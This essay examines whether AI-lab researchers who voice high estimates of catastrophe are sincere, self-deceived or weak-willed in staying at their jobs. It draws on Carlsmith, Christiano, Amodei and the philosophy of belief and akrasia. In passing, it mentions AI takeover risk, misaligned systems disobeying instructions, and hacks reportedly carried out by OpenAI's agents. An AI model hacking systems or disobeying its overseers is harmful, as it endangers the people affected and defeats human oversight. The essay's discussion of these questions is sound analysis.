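In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler objects to the view that we must always do whatever has the best results overall, because it would require people to drop their work, friendships and interests whenever they could do more good elsewhere. He proposes that everyone has a prerogative to give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple M. A person may then choose the worse outcome overall if others lose no more than M times what that person would lose by choosing the better one.

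Scheffler doesn't give a value for M, but we can calculate what different choices would require. Someone who keeps $5,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, valued at $10 million, needs an M of at least 2,000. That is already generous, though ordinary life in a rich country seems to depend on something like it. A researcher who keeps a $300,000 advantage at the cost of 8,000 expected deaths needs an M of about 267,000. If other people would do 99 percent of the work anyway, the required M falls to about 2,700, close to the 2,000 for the person who doesn't donate.

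Donors and researchers also differ in that the person who keeps the $5,000 only fails to prevent a death, while a capabilities researcher may help cause many. Scheffler's prerogative originally treated causing harm and allowing it alike, since he doubted that anyone had explained why causing harm should be worse in itself. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that it would therefore let people harm others for their own benefit, such as by killing a rich uncle for the inheritance. A defender could respond by setting a much lower M for harm than for failing to help. On that version, a safety researcher who could do more good in another job may stay for the sake of colleagues or an interesting problem, but a pretraining researcher who thinks the work adds appreciably to the danger would need a much stronger reason to stay.

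Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) argues that we shouldn't want to be as morally good as possible. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as it can be. Such a person would be too busy helping others to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Wolf thinks their life would be strangely barren, and that someone can be a wonderful person without being perfectly moral.

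Wolf's essay is a good defence of an alignment researcher who goes home at six to practise the oboe, or of a computer scientist who fears AI but prefers to study something else. It is a weaker defence of someone whose passion is making AI more capable. Hinton's delight in discovery is the kind of enthusiasm that Wolf thinks a good life should have room for, but advancing AI, unlike playing the oboe, could endanger other people.

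## Checking whether the researcher thinks staying lowers the risk

A researcher who stays for the money or the pleasure of discovery accepts a slightly greater danger to everyone in return. Many people at AI companies deny making this trade because they think they reduce the danger by being there. In other words, they believe their net share, s, is negative.

### When a higher credence is a reason to stay

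Leaving is the better choice when p × s × L exceeds b. If s is negative, the product is negative too, so a researcher who also gains something from the job should stay however likely they think catastrophe is. A higher p makes the product more negative, which gives this researcher more reason to stay, or to take the job in the first place.

Such a person might even give up money to stay. Suppose Cara does safety research, puts the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion, and thinks the risk would rise by one part in 100,000 if she left. A hedge fund offers her a job worth $300,000 more to her than her present one, so b is now −$300,000. At a credence of 1 percent, the safety she provides is worth $100,000 to her, and she should take the offer. At 10 percent it is worth $1 million, and she should turn it down. Her threshold is 3 percent, the same as when her work added to the danger and nobody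 would have replaced her, but a credence above it is now a reason to stay rather than resign. If she stays, an observer who gets the sign of s wrong will conclude that her credence is below 3 percent when it is actually above.

Only Cara's own estimate of s matters for judging whether she means her "10 percent". Whether she ought to stay also depends on how good her reasons for that estimate are.

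### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an unusually full account of such a decision in November 2025. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was leaving to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave.

Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. He also thought that Anthropic, his new employer, had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. In his view, no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and none should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody.

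He also thought AI's medical and economic benefits didn't justify the current risk, probably even for someone entirely selfish, because that person would be better off waiting a few years for the technology to be made safer. The only viable justification he saw for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway.

He then made two separate judgements. One was that Anthropic as a whole was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A leading AI company can study the most advanced models and publish its findings, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race. The industry looked worse to him without Anthropic, but he added that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.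 He was also wary of any scenario in which the company does the right thing at crippling cost to its business.

Carlsmith's other judgement was about his own effect. He started by assuming that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so working for a harmful company usually does harm. But some jobs reduce harm, even at a harmful company. He knew people who he thought were right to work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. An employee's s can therefore be negative even if the company's is positive, and Carlsmith said that Anthropic's overall effect wouldn't settle his decision.

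His case therefore depends less on Anthropic's virtues and more on the value of one particular job. He raised a serious doubt about that value himself, which is that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He still thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing how a laboratory operates.

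Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would distort his judgement. His colleagues might form an echo chamber, and the company was already absorbing a large share of the people who work on AI safety. Under their agreement, he needed its approval for what he wrote about his work there but could otherwise write freely. A reader asked why he was accepting company stock, since someone who helps judge a model's safety shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the stock would remove much of it. But he said he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for security, his family and freedom in his later career. He planned to accept the stock for now and keep the question under review. An Anthropic employee who also held stock told the reader that the stock biased them far less than their friends and their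 secure, high-status job did.

On this account, Carlsmith had a positive b and a negative s, and both favoured taking the job, so we can't tell from his choice how much each one mattered. His choice is also consistent with a double-digit p, since the danger was his reason for wanting to do the work.

He named several things that could make him leave. The most likely was finding that he could do more good elsewhere. He would also see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public as much as he wanted. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would simply admit it and leave. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy and published safety research, and he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would do so.

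### Safety research and a seat on the board

Marks gives a shorter and blunter account in the September 2026 thread where he supported Coxon. He says the industry keeps going because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He writes that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes his work will reduce the chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

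The explanation of why companies continue includes money, a motive that hardly anyone would offer as a justification. Someone trying to flatter their employer would probably have left it out. He is also modest about his own motives, claiming only to hope that he can help. A hope can be enough for s to be negative if the chance of helping outweighs the chance of making things worse.

Paul Christiano took a different kind of position that week, a seat on the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, with a place on the board's safety and security committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He explained that he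 was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

Christiano writes no code as a director, so it is hard to argue that he speeds up AI directly. The more plausible harm is that appointing a respected critic reassures people who ought to stay worried. He tried to limit this by writing that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

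Christiano may also make no difference. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Christiano's s could therefore be close to zero, though his statement shows he expects it to be negative.

His warnings didn't become milder after he joined. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview in which he said, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His earlier figure of 4 percent already fits that description, since 4 is closer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio, so the increase may be smaller than the headline suggests. His estimate may still have risen, because he said that hundreds of mathematical results, produced by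 AI systems in about a month, had changed his view. A rise would be consistent with keeping his seat, because a director who thinks he can reduce the danger has more reason to stay when it grows.

### Capabilities researchers who say they lower the risk

It is much harder to see how making AI more powerful could make the world safer. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities nevertheless says the work reduces existential risk on net, and estimates around a 25 percent chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

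The remark comes from an online argument about whether people at AI companies are evil. The employee added it in brackets, for context, and gave no reasons for it. In the same comment, the employee says that capabilities work at other AI laboratories is probably quite bad for the world, so the claim depends on Anthropic being better than its rivals and isn't a defence of capabilities research in general.

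The 25 percent also tells us something about how much good the employee must expect to do. Let B be the average reduction in risk if the work helps, and H the average increase if it is a mistake. The work lowers the risk on net only if

0.75 × B > 0.25 × H,

so H has to be less than three times B. Since the employee calls the possible harm immense, the good must be very large too, at least a third as large as the harm. Someone who thought the work would probably help a little but might do immense damage should resign.

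A different argument is that a person who takes a capabilities job frees somebody else to do safety research. It comes second-hand, from a commenter describing the reasoning of an acquaintance at Anthropic who did not work on alignment, had thought hard about the decision and at one point meant to publish an explanation. The commenter explained the argument using two imaginary people, Steve and Jane. Jane knows how to study what happens inside AI models, but she builds software tools because her company needs a product to survive. Steve is better suited to that job, so if he joins, Jane can go back to safety research.

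The economic idea behind this is comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than someone else would by doing it, even if the other person would do it better. Suppose Jane and Steve could produce the following in a year of full-time work.

| | Safety studies | Software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | 10 | 10 |
| Steve | 2 | 8 |

Jane is better at both jobs. But in the time she takes to build one tool, she could do a whole safety study, while Steve could do only a quarter of a study in the time he takes to build one. Steve therefore has the comparative advantage in tools and Jane in safety. They produce 10 studies and 8 tools if Jane does safety and Steve builds tools, but 2 studies and 10 tools if they swap.

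Without Steve, Jane builds 10 tools and does no safety research. If he joins and she moves to safety research, the company gets 10 safety studies and slightly fewer tools, which is a very good result for a capabilities hire. But the company might keep Jane where she is, in which case it gets 18 tools and still no studies. Steve's effect depends on whether a manager moves Jane, which the manager will decide after Steve has signed his contract.

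If another engineer would have accepted Steve's job, Jane would have been free to move anyway, which also limits the credit he can take. He can't say both that he does no harm because someone else would have built the tools, and that he alone made Jane's research possible.

The acquaintance also argued that more competition over products reduces the profits of the companies that are scaling up AI. A sceptical reader asked whether, by that reasoning, it would be good for General Motors to spend $20 billion on a new AI laboratory. The commenter thought it would probably be bad, because the harm from adding another company to the race would outweigh the benefit of slowing OpenAI, but noted that joining a laboratory may be different from founding one.

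Other defenders of capabilities jobs say that worried employees can improve a team's culture, blow the whistle, or gain experience that qualifies them for influential jobs later. One feared that if worried people are the only ones who resign, their teams will become steadily more reckless. But the same defender thought most people could not achieve these things, and would usually advise people concerned about safety not to take such a job. The argument about gaining experience also conflicts with the shortest forecasts. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, so anyone who agrees with him might not expect to have a later career in which to use that experience.

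### Safety work that helps companies build more

A safety researcher's s isn't necessarily negative. AI that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell, so work that makes it follow them better also makes it more profitable. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano developed it as alignment research, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which started the commercial race.

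The two kinds of work are also becoming harder to separate. According to Marks, the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than humans can align today's systems. Carlsmith thought much the same plan amounted to getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, and he called it nowhere near good enough. The plan requires very capable AI, so a safety researcher who is counting on it needs capabilities research to continue for some time.

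Suppose that a safety researcher's findings cut the risk by two parts in 100,000, but that making the company's models more useful speeds up the race and adds one part back. Then s is −1 in 100,000, and the researcher should stay. If the second effect is three times as large, s is +1 in 100,000 and the researcher should leave, even though the research is just as good. Nobody can measure either effect that accurately. Carlsmith thought that parts of the AI safety community had worried too much about accelerating capabilities in this way, and he pointed out that even a long pause would have limited use unless somebody learned how to make AI safe during it.

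Having worried staff may be useful to a company. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that companies try to keep such people because being seen to care about not killing everyone is good for business. He also predicts that if they all resigned, their more enthusiastic colleagues would rush ahead. He could be right on both points, in which case safety researchers make the company more careful but also make it look more careful than it is.

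### The race argument

Most claims that capabilities work lowers the risk rely on the argument that developers are racing to build superintelligence and one of them will succeed, so it should be the most careful one.

Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if a careful company built it first and a 20 percent risk if a careless one did. A researcher who raises the careful company's chance of winning by one in 100,000 cuts the overall risk by one in a million. But the researcher's work also makes superintelligence arrive sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If each extra year of preparation would cut the risk by one percentage point, speeding up its arrival by 53 minutes cancels the benefit. If a year would cut the risk by five points, less than 11 minutes is enough. The argument for doing capabilities work to help a careful company win is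 therefore weakest for people who think that more time to prepare would greatly reduce the risk.

Dario Amodei now seems to be one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He thinks this was not true in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, a capabilities researcher's s could have been negative then and positive now, even if the person's job and values stayed the same.

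Rival companies can all make the race argument about each other. Alberto says that people created xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. He says they all agree that the worst case is several companies racing because each distrusts the others. At most one company can be the most careful, so any staff at the others who sincerely believe that about their own company are wrong.

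Being the most careful company doesn't guarantee that it lowers the risk, either. Suppose a careless company without competition would take its time, and the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent. When a careful company enters, both hurry, and the risk becomes 15 percent if the careful company wins and 25 percent if its rival does. With even odds of winning, the overall risk is still 20 percent, so the careful company lowers the risk only if it has a better than even chance of winning.

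Governments make the same argument about each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying on the day Coxon resigned that America can't pause because China won't. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. According to Constantin, he thinks the companies should stop improving their training algorithms now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. Unsophisticated intruders had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. If the companies race ahead and later want to slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their work and keep advancing. On this view, an American capabilities researcher's work may help both sides. Christiano admits that few people share this view.

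Under some theories of rational choice, people should act as they would want everyone in their position to act, which might seem to require Anthropic to stop. Carlsmith answered that some competitors say they would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic couldn't count on them to match its restraint. But this answer supports continuing only while such competitors are close behind. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of a pause if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

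### Amodei's agreement with Coxon

Five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026). In his essay on pacing, which he had just published, Amodei shared Coxon's fear of AI systems that build their own successors. Coxon had suggested that governments or companies might need to temporarily ban improving capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

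paddo finds this infuriating. Coxon's own thread had explained that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. Coxon left because of that argument, paddo writes, and his chief executive responded by agreeing with him about the danger and restating it. In paddo's view, the agreement cost nothing, and the real dispute is about who gets to hold the wheel.

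That may be a fair criticism of Amodei, but it counts against the charge of insincerity. He and Coxon could largely agree about the danger and still make opposite choices because they disagreed about the effect of Anthropic's work. Coxon treated the company as part of the threat, while Amodei treated it as a protection. A critic who knew only that Coxon had resigned and Amodei had stayed might have guessed that they had very different estimates of the risk.

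In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thinks Anthropic helps. He argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers behave, so building AI is not like throwing dice with fixed odds. Anthropic was meant to make the whole industry safer through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. For example, when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

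He admits a tension in the strategy. Being ahead helps Anthropic raise other companies' standards, but it also accelerates the field. He thinks the company's record vindicates its choices, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

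Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This is a serious gap, because the strategy depends on careful developers being able to make the risk small. If even the most careful company would probably lose control of superintelligence, as Christiano expects unless alignment improves, it matters much less who wins.

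Anthropic announced some restraint with the second essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level he fears. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks, while Amodei himself estimates that it would take a year or two to reduce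 the risk greatly.

The delay in pretraining is better evidence than a television interview, because it slows Anthropic down in a race the company says it must not lose. The delay may not have cost much money, however. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

### What would count against the claim

Someone who says that they are lowering the risk may be wrong, or may not believe it. Different observations bear on each possibility.

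A person who stays only because of the race should welcome anything that would end it for everyone. If a company's staff say they would gladly slow down if their rivals had to, but the company fights a rule that would bind them all, that counts heavily against the company's explanation, and against that of any employee who defends the lobbying. Axios reports that the New York politician Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of something similar, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but if it objects to every version, something other than its rivals is stopping it from slowing down.

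If a safety researcher's work has, after a few years, never delayed a release, changed how the company trains a model or given other laboratories something they could use, it probably isn't lowering the risk. If an engineer claims to free colleagues for safety research, somebody could check whether any colleagues moved to it. If Amodei is right about a race to the top, competitors will adopt Anthropic's practices even when these are expensive. His argument would look much weaker if they copied only the cheap ones.

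These facts could show that someone is mistaken without showing that they are insincere. To doubt their sincerity, we would need to see them learn that the work wasn't helping and carry on with the same explanation. We could also look at how they respond to an offer of safety work with a clearly larger effect but lower pay. If the risk is really why they are in their current job, the offer should tempt them. Refusing it wouldn't show that someone like Carlsmith is insincere, because he says he also gives weight to money and family, but it would count as proof against someone who claims to care only about the risk.

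A researcher's claim that staying lowers the risk is most suspect when they would treat any development as support for it. They might say that the company must catch up when it is behind and keep its lead when it is ahead, and that rising danger makes the work more urgent while falling danger proves it is succeeding. They may be sincere, but they would have given the same explanation whatever happened, so we can learn almost nothing from it about why they stay.

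People can protect themselves against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Carlsmith's condition about public writing is a good one because outsiders can see whether he has stopped writing publicly. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has said that he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether governments and rivals would respond to it or laugh. Outsiders could check the first condition if the company published its findings. The second depends on a political forecast, and someone who would rather stay can always find reasons to predict that a pause would achieve nothing.

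## Telling insincerity, self-deception and weakness of will apart

A researcher who says "10 percent" and always finds a reason to stay may be lying about the number or fooling himself about the reason. He may think he ought to go and never get round to it. He may also be doing none of these things. Three questions help to separate the possibilities:

1. Does he hold the credence he states?
2. Does he judge that, all things considered, he ought to leave?
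3. Does he stay all the same?

If he knows that the answer to the first question is no, he is insincere. If the answers to the second and third are both yes, he is weak-willed. If he holds the credence and doesn't think he ought to leave, he is neither, whatever we think of his conduct.

Dan is a hypothetical engineer who works on pretraining and has told a journalist that he puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent. Each row of the table describes a different version of him.

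| What is true of Dan | Holds 10%? | Thinks he ought to leave? | Stays? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks 1% and says 10% to fit in with his colleagues | No | No | Yes | Insincere |
| He thinks his work makes catastrophe less likely, and has checked | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| He tells himself the same thing, and avoids checking | Yes | No | Yes | Self-deceived, but neither insincere nor akratic |
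| He thinks somebody else would do the work, and he likes the money | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| He has never asked himself whether he should leave | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| He has concluded that he should go, but keeps putting it off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Akratic |
| He has concluded that he should go, and resigns | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| He thinks 1%, says 10%, and thinks even 1% is reason enough to go | No | Yes | Yes | Insincere and akratic |

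A journalist who knew only that Dan had said "10 percent" and still had his job couldn't tell seven of these eight apart.

If Dan has never asked himself the question, he isn't weak-willed, though he is easy to mistake for someone who is. Weakness of will means acting against your own judgement, and Dan, like the survey respondent who typed "10" and went to work the next day, hasn't made one. He may instead be careless, which is a serious fault in someone who thinks he might be helping to kill everybody.

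The last row shows that the critics' two explanations can both be true of one person. Dan can exaggerate a risk without thinking it negligible.

### Testing the marketing explanation

Most people who think that Dan doesn't hold his stated credence suspect that the warnings are marketing. If they are right, employees should sound calmer in private than in public, the warnings should come when they are most useful as marketing, and the people with the most to gain should warn the loudest.

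The evidence on insincerity suggests that insiders understate their fear in public rather than exaggerate it. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left before any equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Still, someone who has just resigned in protest has a reason to say that former colleagues secretly agree. But Axios' reporters, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, also thought those people sounded increasingly spooked.

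For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some thought the companies should stop training new models. Talking to a reporter isn't quite private, and although a press office could plant alarming leaks, it would be very unlikely to plant these. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and an investor who believed the sources would expect the companies' best products to be late or never go on sale.

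The timing fits the marketing explanation better, since Coxon and Evan Hubinger posted about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes an insider who said, a month before those posts, that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". The July hacks by OpenAI's agents had given people an obvious reason to voice concern, whether or not a listing was coming. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies had to assure governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks while they courted Wall Street, and a colleague announcing that AI could kill everyone doesn't help with that. Mills' report came out five days after the listing, but this is weaker evidence against the marketing explanation than it seems, because the shares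 still trade and employees still own many of them.

Rank is harder to interpret. Samuel Marks claims that senior employees are more worried, but a cynic would have predicted the same because they hold more stock. Whether senior people exaggerate their worry in public would separate sincerity from financial interest, and Coxon says they understate it. Employees at more than one company told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which complicates Marks' claim. Marks and these employees may be thinking of different people, since a senior researcher isn't necessarily an executive. An executive may also be very frightened and still look complacent to a subordinate who wants a training run stopped.

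Overall, marketing poorly explains what individual employees believe. According to Fortune (2026), Marks also said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which would be an odd way to market a product that businesses are meant to rely on. Marketing better explains what companies do with those beliefs. A company with hundreds of worried employees doesn't need any of them to lie, because it can give a platform to those whose worries suit it and discourage the rest.

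### Public numbers that are too low

Coxon's remark about executives suggests that public estimates may be insincerely low. The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of concealment in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, and used "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one believes, which better describes a false p. His best-known example is Eastern Europe before 1989, where many people who disliked communist rule pretended to support it. Because they hid their views from each other, they underestimated how many others agreed with them, and the speed of the collapse surprised almost everyone.

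Kuran explained the speed by supposing that people differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose ten employees all privately put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent but say 5 percent in public. The first will tell the truth even if nobody else has, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up telling the truth. If the first employee were slightly more timid and also needed one other person to go first, all ten would keep saying 5 percent, although their private estimates would be the same. An outsider who took the public figures at face value would think that opinion had changed dramatically in the first case and that the employees were complacent in the second.

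Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all went public on the same night, which looks a little like the start of such a cascade. But Hubinger and Marks may not have needed encouragement, since their chief executive had publicly said "25 percent" the year before.

Social pressure can also push estimates up. If everyone at Dan's lunch table says "20 percent", someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent may say "10 percent" to avoid an argument. We could tell which way the pressure runs by comparing the estimates people at one laboratory give under their own names with the ones they give anonymously. The surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier didn't make that comparison.

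If Dan says the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent but privately thinks it is 25, he is insincere. But a critic who exposed the lie would find his career choice even harder to explain, because Dan keeps going to work believing the danger is two and a half times as great as he admits.

### Sincere judgement and divided belief

Suppose Dan is sincere. Whenever he considers the chance of catastrophe, he concludes that it is about 10 percent, and he can defend that figure at length. Yet he never thinks about the danger on his own at work, he feels no dread when a training run goes well, and he is startled each time a colleague mentions the risk. It isn't obvious what he believes about it.

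In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Kaipeng, who has studied the Stoics and sincerely judges that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield and mourns his friends much as anyone else would. Another character reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it the next morning.

Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions. He quotes Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to say so without hesitation, but also to skate warily, to shudder, to imagine accidents and to warn other skaters. If someone has only half of these dispositions, Schwitzgebel argues, it is wrong to say either that he believes it or that he doesn't. He compares such a person to a computer that is stable except after a print job. He would call it stable if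 his son wanted to play games on it, but unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. Similarly, a conference organiser who wants to know which side Dan would take in a debate can say that he believes in the danger. A regulator who wants to know whether Dan would notice a warning sign at work might be wiser to assume that he doesn't.

Schwitzgebel adds that a single number is often inadequate for describing someone's degree of belief, because the dispositions vary in so many ways. Dan's 10 percent may accurately describe how he argues but be a poor guide to what he notices, fears or plans for.

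Tamar Gendler describes the split differently in *Alief and Belief* (2007). She considers visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that juts out thousands of feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many feel dizzy and cling to the sides. Gendler says that alongside the belief they have an "alief", a more primitive state that a person's surroundings or thoughts can set off automatically. An alief combines a picture of the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. On the Skywalk, these are seeing a long drop, being afraid and wanting to get off.

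Gendler distinguishes alief from deception, self-deception, doubt and forgetting. Visitors who hesitate on the glass Skywalk aren't deceiving others or themselves, since they readily say that the glass is safe. They aren't in doubt either, because nobody steps off feeling lucky that the glass held, as people do after surviving a round of Russian roulette. And they haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do something more dramatic than hesitate.

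Dan would be the reverse of the Skywalk visitor. He believes there is danger, but a pleasant office sets off an alief of safety. This would explain why he sleeps well. It explains his career much less well, because signing a contract is deliberate, and Gendler thinks people's beliefs are reflected in what they endorse, how they would bet and how they behave overall. Alief might still help explain why he never considers leaving, since nothing around him prompts the question.

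Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler separates habitual responses from considered judgements too neatly. Our habits respond to evidence, as when we start walking towards a new parking space without thinking about it, and our considered judgements often don't. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent may be influenced as much by which views their friends find respectable as by any argument.

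In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom also suggests that the credence itself may change with a person's situation or mood. Kaipeng's credence that death is bad might be 0.1 in the barracks and 0.9 once he thinks he is about to die. Dan's probability of catastrophe might be 10 percent on the evening he reads a frightening safety report and 2 percent on Monday, when he is fixing a bug. Schwitzgebel had objected that we then couldn't say what someone believes while they are mowing the lawn. Rowbottom replies that only certain triggers need to move the credence, so it may be steady in between. He also suggests that when we ask what a moody person believes, we usually mean what they believe when calm.

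Rowbottom also argues that people can be wrong about their own credences. Drawing on Frank Ramsey, he says that when we judge how strongly we believe something, we are often judging how we would act in imaginary circumstances. We aren't good at predicting this. Many people imagine they would step in to stop a violent crime in public, but studies of bystanders suggest that few do. Dan's "10 percent" may therefore be a sincere but mistaken guess about himself.

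These views disagree about whether Dan has one true credence for his career to reveal. On Gendler's view, he believes what he says, and his unconcern reveals an alief. On Rowbottom's, he has a credence at any given moment, but it may change over a ten-year career. On Schwitzgebel's, he may have no single credence. None of these views supports the charge of insincerity, because on each of them Dan means what he says when he says it.

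In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel gives critics some support by arguing that we shouldn't credit people fully with a belief unless they live by it. He also warns against excusing every mismatch between belief and behaviour. A skater who fails to warn the others because the sun has blinded him can still believe the ice is thin, but if we accept an excuse for everything he does, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. A critic could fairly ask how many excuses we should allow Dan. But someone with Ana's values needs no excuse for staying, because a 10 percent risk gives her no reason to resign. We would have more reason to doubt her belief if she never worried, never warned anyone and took no interest in evidence that the risk had changed.

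### Judging that one ought to leave

Some philosophers have denied that akrasia is possible. Socrates said that nobody who believes another course of action is better will continue with the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes R. M. Hare's modern version of this view. Hare thought that sincerely agreeing "I ought to leave" includes telling oneself to leave, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command will obey it if they can. On this view, if Dan stays, either he is psychologically unable to go or he doesn't really think he ought to. Perhaps he means only that other people would say he ought to.

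Some researchers who act against their own better judgment are visibly tormented, but probably not all. The encyclopedia quotes J. L. Austin's example of a diner at an Oxford high table who is tempted to take two portions of an ice-cream dessert when there is one for each person. He takes both, without losing control or snatching at the dish. Austin remarks that people often give in to temptation calmly, even with finesse.

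Donald Davidson gave the standard definition of weakness of will, or akrasia, in 1970. By his definition, Dan's staying is akratic if he stays intentionally, believes he is free to leave, and judges that leaving would be better, all things considered. Davidson was certain that people act this way, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that people who judge one option better than another want it more. The second is that people who believe they are free to choose either option, and intentionally choose one, choose the one they want more.

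Davidson resolved this by distinguishing two judgements. Dan may conclude that the considerations he has weighed favour leaving, without concluding unconditionally that leaving is better. The encyclopedia compares him to Hercule Poirot, who can see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard and still not be ready to name him as the murderer. The two principles apply only to the unconditional judgement, so Dan can make the first judgement and stay without contradicting himself. Davidson still thought he was being irrational, because reason requires us to act on our view of all the relevant considerations.

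Many philosophers think people can act against even an unqualified judgment about what is best, which Davidson denied. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says flatly that it would be best to stop and that he is drinking anyway. Unlike Poirot, he doesn't seem to be withholding a verdict. If Sam is possible, so is a researcher who says, "I should have left a year ago," and means it without qualification.

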